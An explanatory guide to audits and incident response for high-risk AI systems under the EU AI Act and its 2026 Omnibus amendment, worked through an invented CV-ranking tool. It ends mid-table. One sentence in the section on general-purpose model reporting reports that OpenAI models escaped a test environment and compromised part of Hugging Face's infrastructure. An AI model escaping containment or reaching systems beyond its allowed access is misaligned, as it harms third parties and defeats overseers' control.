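# Audits and incident response plans for AI systems under the EU AI Act

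## What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems, and from when

An operational audit of an AI system systematically examines how the system and the controls around it work in use, judged against stated criteria. An incident response plan sets out in writing the roles, triggers and steps for detecting, containing, investigating, reporting and repairing a failure. Any organisation can adopt either voluntarily, but the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) makes much of what they contain compulsory for high-risk systems.

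The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and it imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels of risk on its overview page, *AI Act*. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use under strict conditions. The third covers systems such as chatbots, whose makers must mainly tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The fourth covers all other systems, which the Act leaves almost untouched. In its FAQ, the Commission repeats an estimate from the time of the original proposal that 85% of AI systems fall into this last group.

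In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, or the Omnibus. It took effect on 27 July and postponed most high-risk duties, so guidance from before that date often gives the wrong deadlines. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amended wording with each insertion and deletion marked.

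### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. Both depend on the provider's intended use for the system and hardly at all on its technology. The same text-ranking model can be high-risk when a company sells it for screening job applicants but carry almost no duties when the company sells it for sorting recipes.

The first way an AI system can count as high-risk is through Annex III, which lists specific sensitive uses in each of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The listed uses include sorting CVs for recruitment, scoring exams, and credit scoring that decides whether someone gets a loan. Annex III does not cover other uses in these areas, such as booking meeting rooms for a personnel department.

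Under Article 6(3), a system on the list does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically process personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as likely performance at work. A tool that ranks job applicants profiles them, so it does not qualify.

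The second route is through Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws. A system is high-risk by this route if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment, which is an outside check before sale. The Commission gives the example of an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. Control software that keeps a lift from moving with its doors open would be another example.

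The Omnibus narrowed this second route. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, alongside cars and aircraft, where sectoral law sets most of the requirements. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

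Some systems are still hard to classify, and official guidance on these borderline cases is late. The European Commission had planned to publish its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in February 2026, but a draft was open for public comment until 23 July 2026. It includes worked examples of systems that are and are not high-risk.

### Providers and deployers

The Act divides most of the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the system under its own authority. A company that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

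Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general writing assistant to score applicants may therefore take on a provider's duties. The original provider must then help, which under the Omnibus means supplying the technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it has clearly ruled out high-risk use.

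In an invented example, a software company starts selling a tool in January 2028 that ranks CVs for employers. The company trained the tool's underlying model solely for this purpose, and 120 employers in three Member States use the tool to handle 40,000 applications a month. The tool is high-risk under the employment heading of Annex III, the company is its provider, and each employer is a deployer. Because the tool is not based on a general-purpose AI model, national market surveillance authorities (the public bodies that inspect AI systems on the market) supervise it, not the Commission's AI Office.

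### The requirements and the fines

Articles 9 to 15 set out what a high-risk system must be like. The provider answers for all of them:

- **Article 9, risk management:** identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat the exercise over the system's whole life.
- **Article 10, data governance:** use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and examine them for bias.
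- **Article 11, technical documentation:** write, before sale, the file from which an authority can judge whether the system complies, and keep it current.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** build the system so that it logs events automatically.
- **Article 13, information for deployers:** supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** design the system so that people can understand its output, disregard it and stop the system.
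- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** reach an appropriate level of each, including resistance to manipulated data.

The provider must also run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment before the first sale. Deployers have lighter duties under Article 26. An employer using the CV-ranking tool must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and check that the input data it controls suit the tool's purpose. It must also monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and inform its workers and the applicants that it is using the tool.

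Breaches of most of these duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a reprint of the consolidated text, gives both ceilings. For small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage, and the Omnibus extended that relief to small mid-caps, the next size up. At 3%, a small provider with a turnover of €20 million faces at most €600,000, and a group with a turnover of €2 billion faces up to €60 million.

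The €15 million ceiling in Article 99(4) applies to a list of specific duties that includes neither post-market monitoring (Article 72) nor incident reporting (Article 73). A provider that fails to report can still be penalised, because Member States must set penalties for any infringement of the Act. A provider without a reporting procedure also breaches Article 17, on quality management, which the list covers through Article 16. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the new Article 75c lets the Office fine infringements of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". For the CV-ranking tool, the penalty for the missed report itself depends on national law.

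### The dates after the Omnibus

The Act has applied in stages since February 2025. These are the dates that matter for a high-risk system:

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | General application date: every provision without a date of its own |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on post-market monitoring plans |
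| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The original dates, 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I, still appear in some sources, and even recent pages can be wrong. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law-firm post from the month the dates changed, gives the right high-risk dates in its text but the wrong ones in its closing timeline.

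The legislators explained the postponement in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Omnibus. Harmonised standards, the European technical standards that translate the Act's broad requirements into things an engineer can build and test, were late. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply once the Official Journal cites them. National authorities and the bodies that carry out outside assessments were also late. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise the cost of compliance without justification.

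Member States had until 2 August 2025 to designate their market surveillance authorities. Almost a year later, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of a designated point of contact, and three more notifications were awaiting a final national decision, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the start of the high-risk rules depend on the standards. The rules would apply some months after it confirmed that enough support was available, with a delay of at most 16 months for Annex III and 12 for Annex I. Parliament and Council dropped the condition and fixed the latest possible start dates as the actual ones. Providers now know when the rules will start, but the standards may not be ready by then.

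Under amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to the operators of a high-risk system sold before the new date only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Recital 39 applies this exemption to the system's type and model. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that if one unit is lawfully on the market in time, the provider may keep selling units of the same design. A rival CV-ranking tool that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore be sold to new customers in 2029 without meeting Articles 9 to 15, while the tool from January 2028 must meet them from its first sale.

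It is uncertain how long software can keep that exemption. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) equates a significant change of design with a "substantial modification". The Act defines that term by reference to what the provider planned for in its first conformity assessment, but an exempt system never had one. Recital 39 refers to individual units, which suits a medical device better than a model that its provider retrains every month, and it contains no test for routine updates. A provider that relies on the exemption should at least keep a dated record of the design and every change to it.

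The exemption for older systems intended for use by public authorities ends in 2030. It does not cover new systems, so one that a ministry buys in 2028 for an Annex III use must comply at once.

### Does anyone owe an incident report today?

Since the Omnibus, the duty to report serious incidents applies before the article that determines which systems are high-risk. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, meaning incidents or malfunctions that lead to one of four listed kinds of harm, to the market surveillance authority. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, and amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Both articles have therefore applied since the general application date of 2 August 2026, which still stands, as FPF (2026) notes in its chart of the timeline. Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is in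 Section 1 of Chapter III and does not apply yet. A website that reprints the Act gives the date of application as 2 August 2026 on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* and as 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*.

On one reading, providers must already report serious incidents. The legislators chose which sections to postpone and left Chapter IX out. They can hardly have overlooked it, since the same law reworded Article 72 and redirected some Article 73 reports to the AI Office. A company can also recognise its own product in Annex III before Article 6 applies. The main reason for the delay was that harmonised standards weren't ready, and providers don't need those to tell an authority that a system has hurt someone.

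On the other reading, no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies, so the duty exists but binds nobody yet. Article 3, which contains the Act's definitions, does not separately define a high-risk system. Other parts of the Omnibus fit this view. Guidance on the monitoring plan under Article 72 is due in September 2027, three months before the Annex III date and more than a year after the first reading would have made the plan compulsory. Recital 42, on machinery, groups Articles 72 and 73 with the requirements that the machinery rules must reflect by August 2028, a date the legislators chose to match the start of the high-risk rules. The first reading is also awkward because Section 5 of Chapter III, which contains the articles on conformity assessment and registration, was not postponed either. Providers would therefore already have to assess their systems against requirements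 that do not yet apply.

Article 111(2) probably exempts older high-risk systems from Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents. Suppose Article 6 is no obstacle and a hiring tool in use today is high-risk. Because its provider placed it on the market before 2 December 2027, "this Regulation" as a whole applies to that provider only if the tool's design changes significantly on or after that date. A change made in 2026 would not count. Read literally, Article 111(2) would even exempt an older high-risk chatbot from the transparency rules that bind ordinary chatbots, and a court might read it more narrowly for that reason. But if the court limited the exemption to duties specific to high-risk systems, it would still cover Article 73.

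No official statement appears to address directly when incident reporting for high-risk systems starts. In September 2025, before the Omnibus, the European Commission announced that the reporting rules would apply from August 2026 and published draft guidance on them. It had not published the final version when the Omnibus took effect. The closest to a current view is the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, revised after the Omnibus. It lists the rules that authorities enforce from 2 August 2026: those on general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy. The list does not include high-risk incident reporting, and "rules for high-risk AI systems in Annex III" appear under December 2027. Data Protection Report also states that the obligations of high-risk providers and deployers start on the later dates.

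The second reading is stronger, so a provider of an Annex III system most likely does not have to file Article 73 reports before 2 December 2027, though only the Court of Justice could settle the question. The risk of guessing wrong is also limited for now. Articles 16 and 17 do not yet apply, so a missed report cannot lead to a fine of up to €15 million through those articles. The provider would face only whatever penalty national law sets for breaching Article 73 itself.

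Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act.

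### An incident response plan in pieces

A provider that complies with the following articles will have written the parts of an incident response plan, although the Act does not require a single document by that name.

Article 17 provides the framework for incident response. It requires the provider's quality management system to include procedures for reporting serious incidents and communicating with authorities and customers, and to set out the responsibilities of management and staff. To detect incidents, providers must carry out post-market monitoring under Article 72, and deployers must monitor the system in use and alert the provider under Article 26. To contain them, Article 14 requires a means of stopping the system, and Article 26 requires deployers to suspend use when they have reason to think the system presents a risk. The logs required by Articles 12 and 19 preserve the evidence.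 Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority and then investigate it. Under Article 20, the provider must bring a non-compliant system into conformity, or withdraw, disable or recall it. What the provider learns then feeds into the risk management required by Article 9.

These duties fall on different organisations. The company that makes the CV-ranking tool cannot suspend its use in 120 personnel departments through a procedure for its own staff, and an employer cannot retrain the model. Each organisation therefore needs its own plan, and the plans must be compatible wherever one organisation has to alert the other.

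## The audits a high-risk system can face

A high-risk system undergoes its first formal check, the conformity assessment, before anyone buys it. For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out this assessment alone. For certain biometric systems and many regulated products, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a Member State, carries it out. Once the system is in use, the provider audits itself, customers may want to check the system themselves, and public authorities can inspect it.

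### The provider's self-assessment

Providers assess their own systems in seven of Annex III's eight areas, all except biometrics, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*, part of an online edition of the Act. The company that makes the CV-ranking tool must therefore assess its own product and cannot send it to a notified body instead. The European Union's Omnibus lists the types of system for which a body can seek designation, and recruitment tools are not among them.

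Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, a reprint of the annex, lists three steps for the provider. First, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. Second, it examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Third, it verifies that the design and development process and the post-market monitoring match that documentation. The annex prescribes no test method or sample size, and the person who built the model may also carry out the assessment.

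If the system passes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. If it fails, the provider must fix it before selling it. Nobody outside the company reviews the result at this stage, so a mistaken pass may go unnoticed until a complaint, an incident or an inspection reveals it.

The provider must repeat the assessment only after a substantial modification, which Osborne Clarke's text of the Act defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A company that retrains its CV-ranking model every month should therefore describe the retraining in the first assessment by specifying which data it will add, which tests each new version must pass, and how much the results may change. Otherwise, any retraining that affects compliance could require a new assessment.

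### What auditors look for in a quality management system

In the first step of the self-assessment, the provider checks its quality management system against the European Commission's *Article 17*, which outside auditors also test against. *Article 17* lists thirteen aspects that a provider's written policies, procedures and instructions must cover. The right-hand column below gives invented examples of evidence for the CV-ranking tool.

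| Article 17(1) | Aspect | Evidence an auditor might request |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Compliance strategy, including conformity assessment and handling of modifications | The rule for deciding when a retrained model needs a new assessment |
| (b) | Design, design control and design verification | The reasons for using or excluding each field of a CV |
| (c) | Development, quality control and quality assurance | Approvals for the last three releases |
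| (d) | Tests before, during and after development, and their frequency | The test schedule and the latest results |
| (e) | Technical specifications and standards, and other means where standards leave gaps | A list of requirements that no harmonised standard covers yet |
| (f) | Data management, from collection and labelling to retention | The origin of the training CVs and the instructions to labellers |
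| (g) | Risk management under Article 9 | The entry on discriminatory rankings and the measures against it |
| (h) | Post-market monitoring under Article 72 | The monitoring plan and the data that employers sent back |
| (i) | Reporting of serious incidents under Article 73 | The procedure and the notes from a rehearsal |
| (j) | Communication with authorities, customers and others | A current contact at each of the 120 employers |
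| (k) | Record-keeping | The documentation as it stood on a date the auditor picks |
| (l) | Resources, including security of supply | The plan for losing the cloud host |
| (m) | Accountability of management and staff | The name of the person who can stop a release |

Article 17 requires providers to put this quality management system in place, so procedures that nobody follows do not satisfy it. The effort may be proportionate to the provider's size, as long as it still ensures that the AI system complies. The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises meet some elements in a simplified way, and it requires the Commission to write guidelines on which ones. Product manufacturers can include the thirteen aspects in the quality system that their sectoral law already requires. Banks and other regulated financial institutions satisfy most of Article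 17 by following their own governance rules, but they must still meet the requirements on risk management, monitoring and incident reporting.

### Standards and certificates

A provider may build its quality management system in any way that satisfies Article 17, but the European standard EN 18286:2026 now makes compliance easier to prove. The draft, prEN 18286, came out on 30 October 2025. The law firm CMS describes it as translating Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, adopted the final version on 12 July 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, and it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026.

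The citation of EN 18286 gave providers that follow the standard a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts such a provider has to show where it falls short. CMS notes that the presumption covers only the legal requirements mapped in the standard's Annex ZA. EN 18286 deals with the management system, so a provider that follows every clause must show separately that its tool is accurate, its data are representative and its human oversight works.

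The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, is older and broader than EN 18286. It describes a management system for any organisation that develops or uses AI, and certification companies certify organisations against it. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for those companies, including the competence of their auditors. *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, a comparison with EN 18286 on the data-protection site Dr. Datenschutz, reports that a German version of ISO/IEC 42001 is now available.

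An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity, because only harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal do, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. An organisation also chooses the scope of its own certificate, which might cover its software development in general without any auditor having examined the CV-ranking model. The certified procedures for roles, risks and internal audits can still serve as evidence under Article 17, but the provider has to match them to the article's thirteen aspects and fill the gaps, for instance by adding a procedure for Article 73 reports.

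AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published non-binding guides to the quality management system and the conformity assessment, though it wrote them before the harmonised standard was available. Other standards are still being prepared. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission in late November to make their development more transparent. This matters to auditors because the standards will largely determine what is enough to comply.

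### Assessment by a notified body

Remote face recognition, emotion recognition and other high-risk biometric systems can need an outside assessment by a notified body under Annex VII. A provider may choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards for Articles 9 to 15, or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. It must use a notified body if neither exists or if it has applied the standards only in part. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the provider needs the outside assessment for the restricted part. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

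Every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessor until the Commission cites standards for Articles 9 to 15 or adopts common specifications. EN 18286 does not make self-assessment possible, because it concerns Article 17.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out one examination of the quality management system and another of the technical documentation. The provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which prevents it from applying to several at once and choosing the most lenient assessment.

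The notified body's access widens in stages. It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data it needs. It can demand more evidence or more tests, and if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. It can ask for the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. An assessor who suspects that a face-recognition system fails on darker skin would start with the test data, then move to new tests, and request the model only if those were not enough.

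If the system meets the Act's requirements, the notified body issues a certificate, sometimes with conditions. Otherwise, it must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. A provider whose training data did not meet the requirements has to retrain the system before applying again.

After certification, the provider must tell the notified body about planned changes to its quality management system and about any change to the AI system that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body also carries out periodic audits. For these, it can enter the premises where staff design, develop and test the system. It may test the system again, and it must give the provider a report. Annex VII does not specify how often these audits take place.

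Auditing an organisation and testing a model call for different skills. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) report in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that Europe's accreditation bodies, which judge the competence of assessors, prefer the product-certification standard EN ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII work. They point out that accreditation only for auditing management systems does not establish the competence to assess a technical system. VDE, the German electrotechnical association, expects a further standard, prEN 18285, to make assessments more consistent by setting out phases, checkpoints and types of evidence.

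### Products under Annex I

Manufacturers of lifts, medical devices and other regulated products must already follow a conformity procedure. The Act adds Articles 9 to 15 to that procedure, so that one assessment covers both laws. A system that falls under both Annex III and Section A of Annex I also uses this combined procedure.

This arrangement used to have a serious gap. Jacobs and colleagues compared the procedures in the product laws and found that many let an assessor examine a design or a finished product without auditing the manufacturer's quality management system. That can work for a pressure valve, but an AI model may change after sale, and its safety then depends on how the manufacturer notices and responds. The Commission's 2025 proposal would have added the missing audit but dropped the provisions on testing the AI system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that, under some product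 procedures, assessors would then have checked the manufacturer but not the AI system.

The final Omnibus requires assessors to examine the quality management system and audit it periodically, and gives them the same staged access to data, tests and models as under Annex VII.

Manufacturers can still avoid a notified body in two ways. First, where product law lets a manufacturer that applies harmonised standards assess its own product, the manufacturer may still do so if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Second, most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment under the medical device rules. Because Article 6 makes outside assessment a condition of high-risk status, the high-risk requirements don't apply to AI in those devices, even where a failure could kill. Jacobs and colleagues call for an urgent correction, but the Omnibus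 did not make one.

Notified bodies that already work under the product laws can assess AI systems if their existing approval covered criteria such as independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. They may end up testing systems against fewer criteria, because the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where equivalent product rules can replace parts of the Act.

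### Internal audits and checks by customers

Article 17 requires tests at set intervals after development, and Annex VII requires providers to describe how they keep their quality management system effective. A regular internal audit is the obvious way to keep it effective, though Article 17 does not mention internal audits by name. For a self-assessed system such as the CV-ranking tool, this audit may be the only scheduled review of whether the controls still work.

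In an internal audit, the company sets the criteria, normally Article 17, EN 18286 if the company follows it, and its own procedures. The company also decides what the auditors may see, so they should have a written right of access to data, logs and staff. They should not audit their own work. A bad result does not by itself oblige the company to notify an authority. But if the auditors find that the system breaches the Act, the company must take corrective action under Article 20, and ignoring their report would reflect badly on the company in a later inspection.

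The Act gives deployers, the provider's customers, no general right to audit the provider. An employer that wants to test the CV-ranking tool, see results by sex or age, or send in an auditor needs a contract that allows it. Where the provider processes applicants' data on the employer's behalf, Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires the contract to allow audits by the employer. Those audits cover the handling of personal data, not the quality of the ranking.

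Separate audits for 120 employers would soon become unworkable, so the provider might commission one independent audit a year and share the report. Employers should check that the audit covered the version of the tool they use and the kind of vacancy they use it for. The consequences of a bad report depend on the contract, but an employer with reason to think that the tool presents a risk must suspend its use regardless of the contract.

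Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between a provider and the companies that supply its models, data tools and components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

### Inspection by a national authority

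A market surveillance authority can test a system against any applicable part of the Act. The responsible authority depends on how the system is used. Product authorities supervise AI in products, financial supervisors supervise AI in banks' financial services, and data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies supervise AI used in law enforcement, migration and justice. Each Member State chooses the authority for recruitment tools, so the CV-ranking company may deal with three quite different authorities.

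Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, providers must give the authority full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data where its task requires them. The authority can obtain source code only by reasoned request, and only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has exhausted tests based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. The EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, also lets authorities inspect without notice and acquire samples under a cover identity, and Article 74 allows them to do both remotely. For an online tool, an inspector could presumably open a customer account under another name and submit test CVs.

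An authority that finds a breach can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system, and penalties may follow. If a system presents a serious risk in two or more Member States, their authorities can propose a joint investigation, which the AI Office coordinates. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documents about a system. Since the Omnibus, these bodies request the documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay.

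### Systems that the AI Office supervises

The Omnibus made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of two groups of systems under Article 75. The first is systems built on a general-purpose AI model by the model's developer or another company in the same corporate group. The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. National authorities still supervise systems in the first group that relate to Annex I products, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, as well as certain systems of police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

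The AI Office would supervise a recruitment tool if the company that provides it also trains the general-purpose model it is built on. If a start-up built the same tool on another company's model, national authorities would supervise it. In both cases, national authorities would also supervise the employers that use the tool, unless an employer belongs to the same corporate group as the provider.

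Articles 75a to 75d give the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority and specify some of them. Its officials can enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms, but they need a court's authorisation where national law requires it. The Office can order a company to preserve data, give access to its AI system and explain the system. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors, so a company under its supervision may face a private auditor it did not choose. For systems on very large platforms, the Office starts with the risk assessments and independent audits required by the Digital Services Act.

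The Office is also responsible for third-party conformity assessments of the systems it supervises. In practice, this mainly concerns biometric systems. The provider applies to the Commission, which must assign the assessment to a notified body. The provider pays that body directly.

The Office can impose periodic penalty payments to force a company to submit to an inspection, answer a formal request or carry out an order. These can be up to 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. This wording is ambiguous, but the far more plausible reading is 5% of average daily turnover, which is about €274,000 a day for a group with a yearly turnover of €2 billion. If the limit were 5% of annual turnover, this group could owe €100 million a day, more than the €60 million maximum fine it could face for most breaches of high-risk duties.

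A company can avoid a formal finding by offering commitments, which the Office may make binding. The Commission has drafted detailed rules for these proceedings. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, broadly supports the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) but asks for better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

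### The dispute over self-assessment

Critics object that most Annex III providers assess their own systems. The company that decides whether the CV-ranking tool treats applicants fairly enough to go on sale also earns money from the sale, and no outsider has to agree. Jacobs and colleagues add that Annex VI, unlike Annex VII, does not provide for periodic audits. They argue that a single assessment before sale cannot settle whether a model complies, because it can degrade or become more biased through use. All four write in their own names but work for Germany's national accreditation body, which approves outside assessors and so has some interest in more outside assessment. Their account of Annex VI is nevertheless accurate. Article 72 requires the provider to keep monitoring its system, but no outsider routinely checks whether it does.

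The best argument for self-assessment is a shortage of qualified assessors. Recital 125 of the Act limits outside assessment for an initial phase because existing certifiers have their experience in product safety, where the risks are different. The assessment framework was late even though few Annex III systems need a notified body. If every tool for hiring, lending and education also needed a certificate, providers could wait a long time for one, and the fees would burden small companies most. Outside assessors are not fully neutral either. Most notified bodies are private, and scholars have criticised their contracts with the providers they assess.

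A provider that passes its own tool may never be inspected. National authorities have strong powers, but nobody has to inspect any particular tool, and many Member States were late in setting up their authorities. Defenders of self-assessment also cite later inspection, but that argument is weaker because of these gaps.

The shortage of assessors justifies relying on self-assessment alone at first, but not permanently. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend Annex VII "or parts thereof" to the other seven areas, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. One middle course would be to require approval and periodic audits of the quality management system without a full examination of every product. To judge how well self-assessment works, the Commission will need national authorities to inspect a reasonable sample of self-assessed systems,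 including some that nobody has complained about.

### Choosing an audit

The law sets the conformity assessment, and authorities decide on inspections. Organisations can choose other audits based on what they need to find out or prove.

| Need | Check | Who does it | Main criteria | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell an Annex III system other than biometrics | Self-assessment (Annex VI) | Provider | Articles 9–15 and 17 | Provider repairs the system before sale |
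| Sell a biometric system without full harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VII assessment | Notified body, or an authority for police and similar uses | Articles 9–15 and 17 | No certificate, so no sale |
| Sell high-risk AI in a regulated product | Product-law assessment | Usually a notified body | Product law, Articles 9–15 and 17 | No sale |
| Learn whether controls still work | Internal audit | Staff or hired auditors who did not build the system | Article 17, EN 18286, own procedures | Corrective action |
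| Check a tool before buying or renewing | Customer audit | Deployer or its auditor | Contract, instructions for use, data protection law | Contract remedies, suspension of use |
| Show customers that the company manages AI systematically | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Certification company | ISO/IEC 42001 | No certificate, with no direct effect under the Act |
| Answer an authority's questions | Inspection | Market surveillance authority or AI Office | Any applicable part of the Act | Orders, fines, withdrawal or recall |

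## Carrying out an operational audit

An operational audit follows much the same order whether the provider's own staff, a hired firm or a customer carries it out. The auditors decide what to examine and against which criteria, gather evidence, grade their findings, and later check the fixes. The CV-ranking tool might have its first operational audit in April 2029, a little over a year after its first sale.

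The method is older than the AI Act. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) divided an internal audit of an AI system into five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Its example was an imaginary company that audits its projects against five ethical principles. In 2022, a team led from the University of Oxford published capAI, a procedure for checking systems against the draft Act. The final Act set legal duties in place of principles that a company could choose for itself, so newer work deals mainly with how to turn those duties into tests and how far to trust an auditor.

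### Purpose, version and boundaries

The auditors first write down a question specific enough to answer, such as "Did the tool rank applicants in March 2029 as described in its instructions, and did recruiters check the rankings?" rather than "Is the tool compliant?" *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes narrow audits, which test a system's outputs with different inputs, from broad ones, which also cover governance and documentation. Narrow audits are good at producing evidence of discrimination, while the Act's duties call for broad ones. An operational audit needs both, because output tests can reveal an unfair ranking without explaining how it got past the provider's checks.

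Auditors can easily test the wrong version when a provider retrains its model every month. The provider's engineers may give them the newest build while some employers still use the previous one, with different settings and an older CV parser (the component that turns a document into data fields). The auditors should record which model, parser and settings are in live use, then submit the same CVs to the live service and to their test copy. If the rankings differ, the test copy does not match the system used to assess applicants.

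Audit results for one version of an AI system may not hold for another. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) offers a checklist for deciding whether two versions count as the same system for regulatory purposes. Part of the checklist compares the qualities the provider claims for each version, such as robustness and fairness, along with the metrics, test data and acceptance thresholds behind those claims. If the versions match, the auditor records which evidence carries over, how long it stays valid and what would trigger a new check. If they do not, the new version needs its own assessment, further documentation or separate monitoring.

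The auditors also need to decide how far the audit extends. An audit limited to the provider's servers covers the parser, the model and the scores, but not how recruiters use the scores. For the CV-ranking tool, the auditors could examine the provider in full and visit perhaps five of the 120 employers, chosen to include all three Member States and both large and small users.

In a yearly audit of a tool with monthly releases, auditors examine only one version in twelve closely. For the other eleven, they can check only whether the provider followed its release procedure. Auditing on fixed dates still makes results comparable over time and catches faults that nobody has complained about. An audit triggered by a problem or a change happens sooner, but only if somebody notices the trigger. The provider should therefore plan one audit a year and add another after a major change, a cluster of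 complaints, a monitoring alarm or a launch in a new country.

### Turning duties into criteria

The Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, which nobody can test until someone decides what level is appropriate for this tool. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes a method for turning the Act's requirements into tests. It groups them under eleven headings: the seven principles of the EU's earlier ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, plus quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. It then breaks each heading into smaller requirements and links those to concrete checks. The method allows different breakdowns for different sectors and risks, so two competent auditors may arrive at different criteria. Auditors should therefore publish their criteria with the results. They should also fix the pass marks before testing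 starts, because a provider that knows its score may be tempted to argue for a pass mark just below it.

The criteria below are invented for the CV-ranking tool. A real audit would have several for each article.

| Article | Criterion | Evidence that satisfies it | Evidence that only appears to |
|---|---|---|---|
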